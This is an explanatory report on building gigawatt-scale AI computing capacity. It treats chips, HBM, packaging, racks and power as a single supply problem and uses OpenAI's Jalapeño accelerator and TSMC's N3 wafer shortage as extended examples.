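# Building AI computing capacity at gigawatt scale: chips, memory, racks and power as one supply problem

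## From chip design to a running data centre: the chain and its units

An AI data centre is a building, or group of nearby buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of the computing happens on accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic these models use. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known; others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a mid-sized city. To run a data centre, a company needs accelerators, memory, networking, cooling, a building and power. These come from largely separate industries, and the data centre can't run until all of them have delivered.

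So the scarcest part sets the total. Suppose that suppliers can provide accelerator chips for 1,000 megawatts of computing and memory for 800, but the site has power for only 600. The company can run 600 megawatts. More chips would not help, and neither would more memory. As a formula, with each input measured by the megawatts of computing it could support:

running capacity = min(accelerators, memory, packaging, racks, cooling, building, power)

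The input in shortest supply limits the whole project, and it may be a minor component. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a shortage of switches or optical modules, which carry data between machines, can delay a site whose GPUs have already arrived. Land, power, cooling, networking and systems "must scale in parallel", according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026).

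The formula is a little too strict, because companies can sometimes swap one input for another. They can burn gas on site until the grid connection is ready, or buy an older accelerator when the new one has sold out. But swapping also takes time. Marciniak notes that buyers may have to rewrite their software and retrain their engineers before they can use a substitute chip.

### One accelerator, from design to first training run

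The chain starts with chip design. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators to sell on the open market, while Google and Amazon design custom accelerators for their own data centres. Broadcom and Marvell do part of the work on many custom chips. Engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, then send the finished design to a manufacturer, a step called tape-out. Few companies compete even at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, reports that three firms hold 74 percent of the market for design software and one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators.

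The manufacturer is a foundry, a company that makes chips for others to sell. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest. In its factories, called fabs, TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which is then cut into many dies, each of them one chip. A process node is a generation of this technology. TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 are successive nodes, and a newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area. According to OECD figures that Marciniak cites, making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

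Some dies come out faulty. The share that works is the yield, and raising it increases output just as adding factory capacity does. A fab that improved its yield from 60 to 75 percent would get a quarter more good chips from the same number of wafers.

Meanwhile, a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several memory dies that sits right beside the accelerator die so that data can pass between them quickly. The three main suppliers are SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the accelerator die and the HBM into one unit with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS, and the chokepoints paper puts TSMC's share of this market at roughly 90 percent. Yield matters here too, and a failure is more expensive because one bad package can waste several good dies.

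Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the packages on boards and fit the boards into racks, the tall cabinets that hold a data centre's equipment. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell finished systems under their own names. The rack used to be a shelf for servers, more or less, but companies now sell rack-scale systems: accelerators, ordinary processors and switches that they design, cool and sell as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 packs 72 GPUs into a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for a common rack in a data centre that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits.)

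Freight companies carry the racks to the site. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that some assemblers shorten the journey by working near their customers, for example in Mexico. The data-centre operator, often a large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, has contractors install the racks and connect them to coolant pipes and network cables. When an operator does not disclose its chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes one quarter of a year between the sale of an accelerator and its deployment.

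Then the site needs electricity. A utility or grid operator studies the connection request, approves it and builds the lines and substations the site requires. Data centre operators who cannot wait generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was to start on gas and take grid power later.

The AI lab comes last. Its engineers test the machines together and start the first training run. The lab may own none of this equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies.

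Each step has its own lead time, the time from a firm order or decision to a working delivery, and these vary widely. A new fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts land, power and the building shell at "often two to three years out", as SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026. For the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, with some of that time still projected. Those figures exclude the search for land and power before construction, so the full lead times are longer. A company that decides in December 2026 that it needs a new fab will probably get its first wafers around 2030. By then, another company could have built a data centre from bare ground and replaced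 some of its chips.

### What a gigawatt measures

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. A typical nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, according to the US Department of Energy's *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (Mueller, 2021). Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which averages about one gigawatt over the year's 8,760 hours. San Diego averages about 800 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). An average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026), so a gigawatt covers about 830,000 homes, somewhat fewer than the million often quoted.

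One data centre can need the entire output of a large power station. The record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A "one gigawatt" figure in a press release can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and the size of the grid connection depends on its value at peak load. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

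Whether some sites count as gigawatt data centres depends on that 30 percent. Stargate Abilene has about 824 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying by 1.3 gives about 1,070 megawatts of facility power, so the site reaches a gigawatt only when measured by facility power.

Accelerators get only part of the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power by multiplying the accelerators' rated power by a factor, 1.74 for many servers, that accounts for ordinary processors, switches and other equipment. With that factor and a PUE of 1.3, about 77 of every 100 watts entering the site go to computing equipment, including about 44 to accelerators. Ostrovsky also puts the chips' share at less than half and attributes a significant part of the rest to cooling. In this calculation, however, the other computing equipment uses about 33 watts, more than the 23 that go to cooling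 and losses.

All of these are capacities, meaning the most a site can draw. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Power also isn't computing. For that, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed collection of accelerators as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing rate. An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the conversion is one division. Epoch AI estimated the Abilene site at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, which comes to about a million H100-equivalents. Set beside IT power, the unit reorders the list of the largest sites:

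| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The first three columns come from Epoch AI, and the last is calculated by division. New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing capacity, probably because Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips, while Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, mostly use Nvidia's.

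I would not lean on the exact figures.

Epoch AI estimates that about one in five of its IT power figures is off by more than a factor of 1.4, which is larger than the gap of under 10 percent between New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Where nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers the likely type from the owner's purchases and calculates the computing figure from the power figure, so the two columns are not always independent. The H100-equivalent counts only peak arithmetic, so it overstates the practical performance of an accelerator with fast arithmetic and slow memory.

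Despite these complications, the industry counts in gigawatts, which works better than counting chips. One Nvidia GB200 contains two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000, and a year later a new generation makes the number hard to compare. A power figure stays useful after the chips are replaced. Nvidia has secured 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI at a campus in Portsmouth, and its finance chief expects the site to support several equipment upgrades over 20 years, SiliconANGLE reported. Power is also a fair guide to cost, because the cost of accelerators per watt has stayed almost flat across generations. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

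There is also a commercial reason to measure capacity in power. A customer who cannot get more power earns the most from the accelerator that does the most work per watt, and Nvidia advertises up to 50 times more output per megawatt from its Blackwell systems than from the previous generation. The company now reports deployment in units of power too, with nearly 9 gigawatts of Blackwell deployed by the end of its 2026 fiscal year.

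### Why leftovers do not make a training cluster

For ordinary cloud computing, a company short of new hardware can assemble a cluster from whatever servers it has, and it will work tolerably well. Most websites and databases need only one server or a few, so it makes no difference to the customer if the next rack holds an older model. The company can still find customers to rent its leftover servers.

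Training a large model is a single job spread over thousands of accelerators. Usually, each accelerator computes its share of a step, then all of them exchange results over the network before starting the next one, so the slowest accelerator determines how long each step takes. If one accelerator in 10,000 runs at half speed and has the same share of the work as the rest, the other 9,999 are idle half the time. This is why buyers want matched machines on one fast network, and why Nvidia describes the data centre as "the new unit of computing".

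Spare space in an ordinary data centre is not much use for AI clusters. A room with power and air cooling for 10-kilowatt racks cannot take a 100-kilowatt rack without a rebuild. Carpinelli and colleagues say AI clusters also need faster networking and storage than conventional cloud facilities have.

Companies can split a training run between sites to use spare power at each, but the links between sites add points of failure. Epoch AI's best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm for about two years. Inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, is much less demanding because each copy of the model needs far fewer accelerators and the copies don't have to stay synchronised. Nvidia reports that inference has already overtaken training as the main workload, so older and mismatched equipment can still be useful for inference if it has power.

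## Designing an accelerator, and how the design fixes what must be supplied

An accelerator used only to answer users' requests can leave out things a training chip needs. In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom presented such a chip, Jalapeño, which was OpenAI's first. OpenAI described the design in August at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on new processors, and let outside analysts into its lab to watch the chip run.

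Long before an accelerator exists, its designers determine how many wafers, memory stacks, switches and kilowatts each unit of computing will need. Suppliers then have to meet those requirements for years.

### From workload to working chip

Engineers start from the workload, meaning what the models do all day and where the hardware sits idle while they do it. A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and for every token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. More arithmetic does not help there, because:

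time per token ≥ bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, but a Jalapeño package holds 216 gigabytes. Designers therefore know from the start that they need very fast memory, and also fast links between packages, because the model has to be split across several of them. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that 128 Jalapeños have enough bandwidth to read the whole model more than 2,000 times a second. Actual speeds are far lower because data takes time to cross the chip and the network, and the arithmetic units have to wait for it.

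Next comes the architecture, which divides the chip's area and power between arithmetic, memory access and communication. OpenAI's architects split Jalapeño into 64 slices and paired each with its own portion of HBM, so that most data travels only a short way. They also decided against separate chips for prefill and decode, although a chip built for one phase can do that phase more efficiently. The balance between the phases shifts through the day, as Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, point out, and under a fixed split the chips in the wrong pool would have nothing to do. (They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry.)

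Engineers then write the chip's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what every circuit does on each clock cycle. During verification, which runs alongside this work, engineers simulate the code to find errors, because an error that reaches the manufactured chip can require another version and months of waiting. OpenAI also built a simulator to predict performance, and its predictions came within 5 percent of the hardware's actual performance.

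In physical layout, engineers use software to turn the code into shapes on silicon. They place the circuits, route the wires and check that every signal arrives in time, which at Jalapeño's clock speed of 1.7 gigahertz means within about 0.6 billionths of a second. The team then tapes out the design, sending it to be manufactured. OpenAI did this in November 2025, with a design that covered the whole CoWoS package as well as the main die.

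Engineers test the first chips back from the foundry by running real models on them, and list what needs fixing. By August 2026 a revised version of Jalapeño was in the fab, with roughly 25 percent more performance per watt than the first. The team must also show that the chips keep working for long periods in a data centre, and OpenAI and its partners are gathering that data until January 2027. Volume production comes last, and Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's output at the end of 2027.

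OpenAI's engineers did the chip's core design, while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI's announcement (2026) also credits Broadcom with the network switches and the silicon implementation, which is roughly the work of turning a logic design into something a foundry can make. Celestica, a Canadian electronics company, developed the boards and racks, TSMC manufactures the chip, and Samsung reportedly supplies the memory.

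A newcomer to accelerator design is paying in large part for its partner's experience. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary by the consultancy Futurum, notes that Broadcom had spent a decade on packaging for custom accelerators, largely for Google's TPUs. OpenAI could therefore use methods that Broadcom had already tried on another company's chips.

### What the nine months cover

OpenAI announced that Jalapeño went from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out" in nine months, and called this probably the fastest cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. The announcement's summary wrongly gives the span as "from design to production", though production had not started. OpenAI's speakers were more exact at Hot Chips, where they counted from the first RTL to tape-out and dated the architecture concept to late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at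 Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

The project had started even earlier. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Broadcom had already worked together for more than 18 months when they signed their formal agreement in October 2025.

| When | Step | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 or earlier | OpenAI and Broadcom begin working together | −19 or earlier |
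| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | −16 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | about −12 |
| Early 2025 | First RTL | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| August 2026 | First published measurements | +9 |
| End of 2026 | First small deployment (planned) | +13 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the first chip's output (planned) | about +24 |

It takes about 40 months to get from the first hire to most of the chips, so the well-known nine months are less than a quarter of that time.

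Development was still fast. A chip like this usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, and Futurum considers 18 to 24 months quick. OpenAI took about 12 months from the concept, or 16 from the first hire. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, describes this as half the usual time, which is fairer than comparing nine months with three years.

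AI models did part of the work. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has described engineers setting hundreds of AI agents to work overnight on verification, timing and chip area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong, adjust the settings and try again. In November 2026 OpenAI published a closer look at the circuits its models had redesigned, and the main numbers appear in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Over the whole chip, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes shrank the circuits of the vector units by about 13 percent and those of the matrix units by about 10. (In August, Shan and colleagues had reported 8 percent for the vector units.)

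OpenAI's tests on silicon confirmed these savings. It is harder to say how much time the models saved, because OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and the close work between its own hardware and software engineers, and no second team designed the same chip without the models. All About Circuits reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC the speed-up from AI "was very surprising to us", but the company has not published a figure.

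The best hint that the method will work elsewhere comes from AMD. OpenAI's models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily, by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this took under five months, and that such progress normally takes about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture.

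### How design choices become orders

OpenAI used the space saved by Jalapeño's smaller matrix units for more computing, and the die is about as big as a die can be. A lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, estimated from a photograph that the die is about 840 square millimetres.

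A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 61 dies of that size, allowing for its round edge. A large die is also more likely to contain a defect, so OpenAI included spare cores and memory channels that allow a die with a small fault to still go into a product. A designer who wants more silicon than one exposure allows has to join several dies in one package, as Nvidia does in Rubin, its newest generation.

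A chip's process node determines which manufacturing capacity it competes for. Jalapeño's compute die uses TSMC's N3P, and a smaller die for the network connections uses N3E. Both are variants of N3, and TSMC is short of N3 capacity.

Memory is the next big order. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) reports that each package carries six stacks of HBM4, the newest generation. HBM4 also needs logic capacity. Memory makers used a memory process for the whole stack in earlier generations, but the bottom die of an HBM4 stack is made on an advanced logic process, according to SemiAnalysis's coverage of the ISSCC 2026 chip conference. Samsung makes that die on its own logic process, SF4, so if Samsung is the supplier, the bottom dies do not add to TSMC's load.

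More stacks also mean a larger package, which takes up more capacity on the packaging lines. An OpenAI patent shows a compute die with 20 HBM stacks, compared with the usual four to eight, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Patent Reveals Custom AI Chip With 20 HBM Stacks*. The patent suggests that the designers would use more memory if they could get it, though it is not a product plan.

Links between chips are a design choice too. Each Jalapeño can send 600 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its rack and another 200 to chips in up to 15 other racks, so a single network can connect 2,048 chips. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches carry the traffic.

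| Design choice | Jalapeño | What a rack of 128 chips needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | about 840 mm², N3P | just over 2 wafers, before losses to faulty dies |
| Memory | 6 stacks of HBM4 | 768 stacks |
| Network | 800 GB/s per chip | about 10 switch chips and 8,192 pairs of copper wire |
| Power | 700 W rating per chip | about 160 kW, with the processors beside it |

The wafer figure is calculated from the die size. The rest comes from Shan and colleagues or follows from their description of the rack.

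The power row shows that a site must supply much more power than the chips' ratings suggest. The accelerator rack draws 130 kilowatts, and a neighbouring rack of ordinary processors draws about 30 more. Together they draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts for each of the 128 accelerator chips. That is 1.79 times the chip's 700-watt rating, close to the factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for many servers. An ordinary air-cooled room can't handle a 130-kilowatt rack, so the decision to put 128 700-watt chips in each rack also limits how the data centre can be built.

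OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. If that means IT power, it is enough for 625 of these double racks, which would hold 80,000 accelerators and require about 1,300 wafers of good compute dies and 480,000 stacks of HBM4. With eight stacks per chip instead of six, the same number of chips would need another 160,000 stacks. The company wants 10 gigawatts of its custom chips running by 2029, a hundred times as much, although later generations will presumably make up most of that.

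### The performance per watt

OpenAI measured Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The ratio was 1.9 against the GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's own open model. Against the newer GB300, it was about 1.7 on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 on Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models.

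"Per watt" here means per watt of the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The calculation leaves out switches, ordinary processors and cooling. If these add about the same proportion of power to Nvidia's racks as to Jalapeño's, the comparison also holds for whole systems.

OpenAI also ran a comparison on DeepSeek R1 that was fairer to Nvidia, in which a GB300 used a version of speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up answers, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. In this comparison, Jalapeño's lead shrank from 1.7 to about 1.5, ServeTheHome reports.

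Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in the lab but did not run the full suite themselves, and the numbers are OpenAI's. The test used single requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Long agent sessions put more strain on memory and on the software that manages it, and OpenAI has not published results for them.

The larger problem is that the comparison was with Blackwell, which uses an older kind of memory. Nvidia's Rubin systems use HBM4, as Jalapeño does, and were starting to reach customers in August, when Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. Shan and colleagues therefore compared Jalapeño with the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt. The two produced about the same number of tokens per dollar, but Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not, so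 OpenAI has room to improve. Nvidia does too, because its software for Rubin was also at an early stage.

If Jalapeño's lead over Rubin holds up, it comes from keeping the arithmetic units busy, which was the purpose of the slices and short data paths. Raw arithmetic doesn't explain the lead, because the revised Jalapeño and a Rubin die at its lower power setting can both do about 19 trillion four-bit operations per second for each watt.

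### Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the open market

Nvidia's Rubin GPUs must suit many buyers, and they handle both training and inference. A company that designs a custom accelerator for its own use can leave out features it does not need.

Google has designed its own accelerators the longest and at the largest scale. *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google develops TPUs with Broadcom for both training and inference, and that in April 2026 it extended the partnership to 2031. Amazon's Trainium also handles both training and inference, and the New Carlisle site shows that a company can fill a gigawatt of capacity with its own chips. Microsoft's Maia 200, introduced in January 2026, is an inference chip like Jalapeño. Meta built its first MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements.

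These chips have similar specifications to each other and to Nvidia's. Trainium3, Maia 200, Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin all use TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, and all need HBM. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of it. In August, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño would get HBM4 before either the TPU or Trainium.

The volumes differ far more. Nvidia has deployed nearly 9 gigawatts of Blackwell systems, about ninety times OpenAI's next goal. Shan and colleagues say that the Microsoft and Meta programmes have not got off the ground, although both companies have worked on them for much longer than OpenAI has on its own. That verdict is harsh, but it makes the fair point that money and a large in-house workload are not enough.

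### Whether custom chips ease the shortage

The strongest reason to build one's own accelerator is limited power. OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space, according to Shan and colleagues. If a site is limited to 600 megawatts, using a chip that does 1.5 times the work per watt adds as much computing capacity as running the old chips on another 300 megawatts, which no utility could deliver as quickly.

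The saving is smaller if memory is the scarce part. OpenAI's figures suggest that on DeepSeek R1, one Jalapeño does about 83 percent of the work of one GB300, with half the rated power and 75 percent of the memory (216 gigabytes against 288). It therefore does roughly 11 percent more work per gigabyte of HBM. On Kimi K2.5 the gain is about 2 percent. A company that runs out of HBM before it runs out of electricity would gain very little by switching to Jalapeño. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, which is newer and harder to obtain than the GB300's HBM3E.

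Custom chips also save buyers some of the supplier's margin, because Broadcom's margins are lower than Nvidia's, though still high. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, which sells the alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, told Axios that companies which want to lead in AI "cannot, should not" depend on somebody else's GPU for such an important part. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* observes that even a modest custom programme gives its owner bargaining power when it buys from Nvidia.

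The main drawback of a new accelerator is its lack of software. Every new family of models needs kernels, small programs that run the basic operations on a particular chip. Nvidia's customers can draw on many years of them, while OpenAI had to start from nothing. OpenAI says that its engineers, with help from its coding models, got three openly downloadable models running well on Jalapeño within two months, none of which were in the chip's original production plan. For some parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts. Shan and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's software advantage may be disappearing, but TechInsights still regards immature software as Jalapeño's weak point. Both can be right for now, because two months is very quick, but a chip that runs three models well in a lab is still some way from serving millions of customers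 reliably.

Even with Jalapeño, OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia and others for both training and inference. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design the chip for training and expects only a limited number of systems this year.

Custom chip designs do not by themselves add manufacturing capacity. Wafers and packaging-line space that TSMC uses for Jalapeño are unavailable for Rubin or Trainium. Total computing capacity rises only if the new chip does more computation with each scarce input, or if its owner's orders lead suppliers to build more capacity.

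Suppliers want to hear about those orders early. In January 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that TSMC now engages with customers "at least two to three years in advance" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Cloud companies, which are mostly customers of TSMC's customers, have begun to ask TSMC directly for capacity.

Most of the Jalapeños are due in late 2027, so a two- to three-year wait for wafers would have meant reserving them between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI then had an architecture and part of the RTL, but no finished chip. Neither company has said when Broadcom reserved the wafers. It probably had to do so before tape-out, and was well placed to as a large customer with several accelerator programmes. Designing the chip in nine months does not shorten the wait for wafers, but it lets engineers decide later what to put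 on them. OpenAI's team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL.

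## Making the logic chips: wafers, fabs and the limits on adding capacity

The newest accelerators and the chips in many phones and laptops are made from TSMC's N3 wafers, and in 2026 TSMC cannot produce enough for all of them. The company is spending more than ever on new fabs, but the next N3 fab will not reach volume production until 2027.

### From blank wafer to finished chip

The fab builds transistors on the surface of a polished wafer and then adds more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them. Most layers go through roughly the same cycle:

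1. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or other material.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist from a patterned plate called a mask.
4. A developer fluid washes away part of the photoresist, and etching removes the film wherever it is now bare.
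5. Inspection machines look for defects and check that the pattern lines up with the one beneath it, to within a few nanometres.

A leading-edge chip needs dozens of these cycles, which usually take three to four months in all. Testing, cutting and packaging come afterwards, and Epoch AI allows about ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. If TSMC starts extra wafers for a customer today, the customer therefore waits about half a year for the extra accelerators.

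The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that depends on the process, often around 0.3. The previous generation of machines uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, so it can print details of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print details of about 12 nanometres even with a smaller aperture of 0.33. The "3" in N3 is the name of a generation and does not measure any part of the chip. Without EUV, a fab has to split a dense pattern between several masks and expose and etch the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

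EUV light is hard to produce and steer. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror loses around 30 percent of the light that reaches it.

The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. It worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the work by buying ASML shares in 2012. A new competitor would need mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, a reliable light source, and a chipmaker willing to risk its production on an unproven machine.

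Memory companies also need EUV machines, so they compete with logic chipmakers for ASML's limited output. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). ASML is adding capacity, but slowly. In July, an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) said ASML had just announced an expansion for 2028.

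### Why large dies use up so many wafers

The number of dies on a wafer follows from simple geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which matter more when the dies are large.

Some of the complete dies will have defects. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is the yield:

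Y = exp(−A × D)

The table applies both formulas to a 100-square-millimetre phone chip and an 840-square-millimetre accelerator die, about the size of Jalapeño's. The calculations use 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which is plausible for a mature leading-edge process, and a price of $20,000 per wafer, Epoch AI's central estimate for N3.

| | Phone chip | Accelerator die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 mm² | 840 mm² |
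| Dies per wafer | 640 | 61 |
| Average defects per die | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Yield | 90% | 43% |
| Good dies per wafer | 579 | 26 |
| Wafer cost per good die | $35 | $760 |

The accelerator die is 8.4 times as large as the phone chip, but a wafer produces 22 times as many good phone chips as good accelerators. Large dies are also much more sensitive to the defect rate. Halving that rate raises the phone chip's yield only from 90 to 95 percent, while the accelerator's rises from 43 to 66 percent, which gives the fab about 50 percent more good accelerators from the same number of wafers.

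Actual yields for large dies are better than the formula suggests, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because designers include spare circuits. Suppose that spare cores and memory channels can make up for any defect in 60 percent of the accelerator die. Then only the other 3.4 square centimetres has to be free of defects, and the yield rises to about 71 percent. That would reduce the number of wafers needed for a rack of 128 Jalapeños from about five to three. Epoch AI uses a range of 50 to 85 percent for yields at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies.

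### How N3 became scarce

For the first years of the AI boom, accelerators took up only a small part of TSMC's leading-edge output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Its methodology gives slightly different figures, about 7 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025, and it has also published a figure of 12 percent for 2025. At any of these shares, AI companies could get many more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. This was much harder with HBM and advanced packaging, because AI companies already used most of the supply.

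*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) puts AI's share of N3 output at just under 60 percent in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

Part of the jump from 11 to 60 percent comes from differences in what the two estimates measure. Epoch AI counts only accelerators from four designers, as a share of N3 and N5 combined. Chiam and colleagues also include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI systems, and they calculate the share of N3 alone.

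Wafer numbers give a better idea of the change. Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries made about 3.8 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2025, so AI's 10 percent share was about 380,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025 alone, a rate of about 1.5 million a year. Even if N3 output did not grow after that, AI's share in 2026 would be about 900,000 wafers, more than twice the 2025 figure. This leaves out Blackwell, which TSMC makes on a version of N5. Processors and network chips account for some of the increase, but most of it must come from accelerators.

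Demand rose so suddenly because the main accelerator families moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia is replacing Blackwell with Rubin, which uses N3, while Amazon has moved to N3 with Trainium3 and Google with its seventh TPU generation. AMD had already moved with the MI350X. A Rubin rack also needs N3 wafers for its Vera CPUs and its switches. CPUs have also become more important because AI agents create more work for them. C.C. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to find the right split of wafers between CPUs and accelerators.

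Chiam and colleagues report that the first version of N3 had poor yields and cost too much for its small gain in density. N3E, which needs far fewer EUV layers and costs less, attracted more customers.

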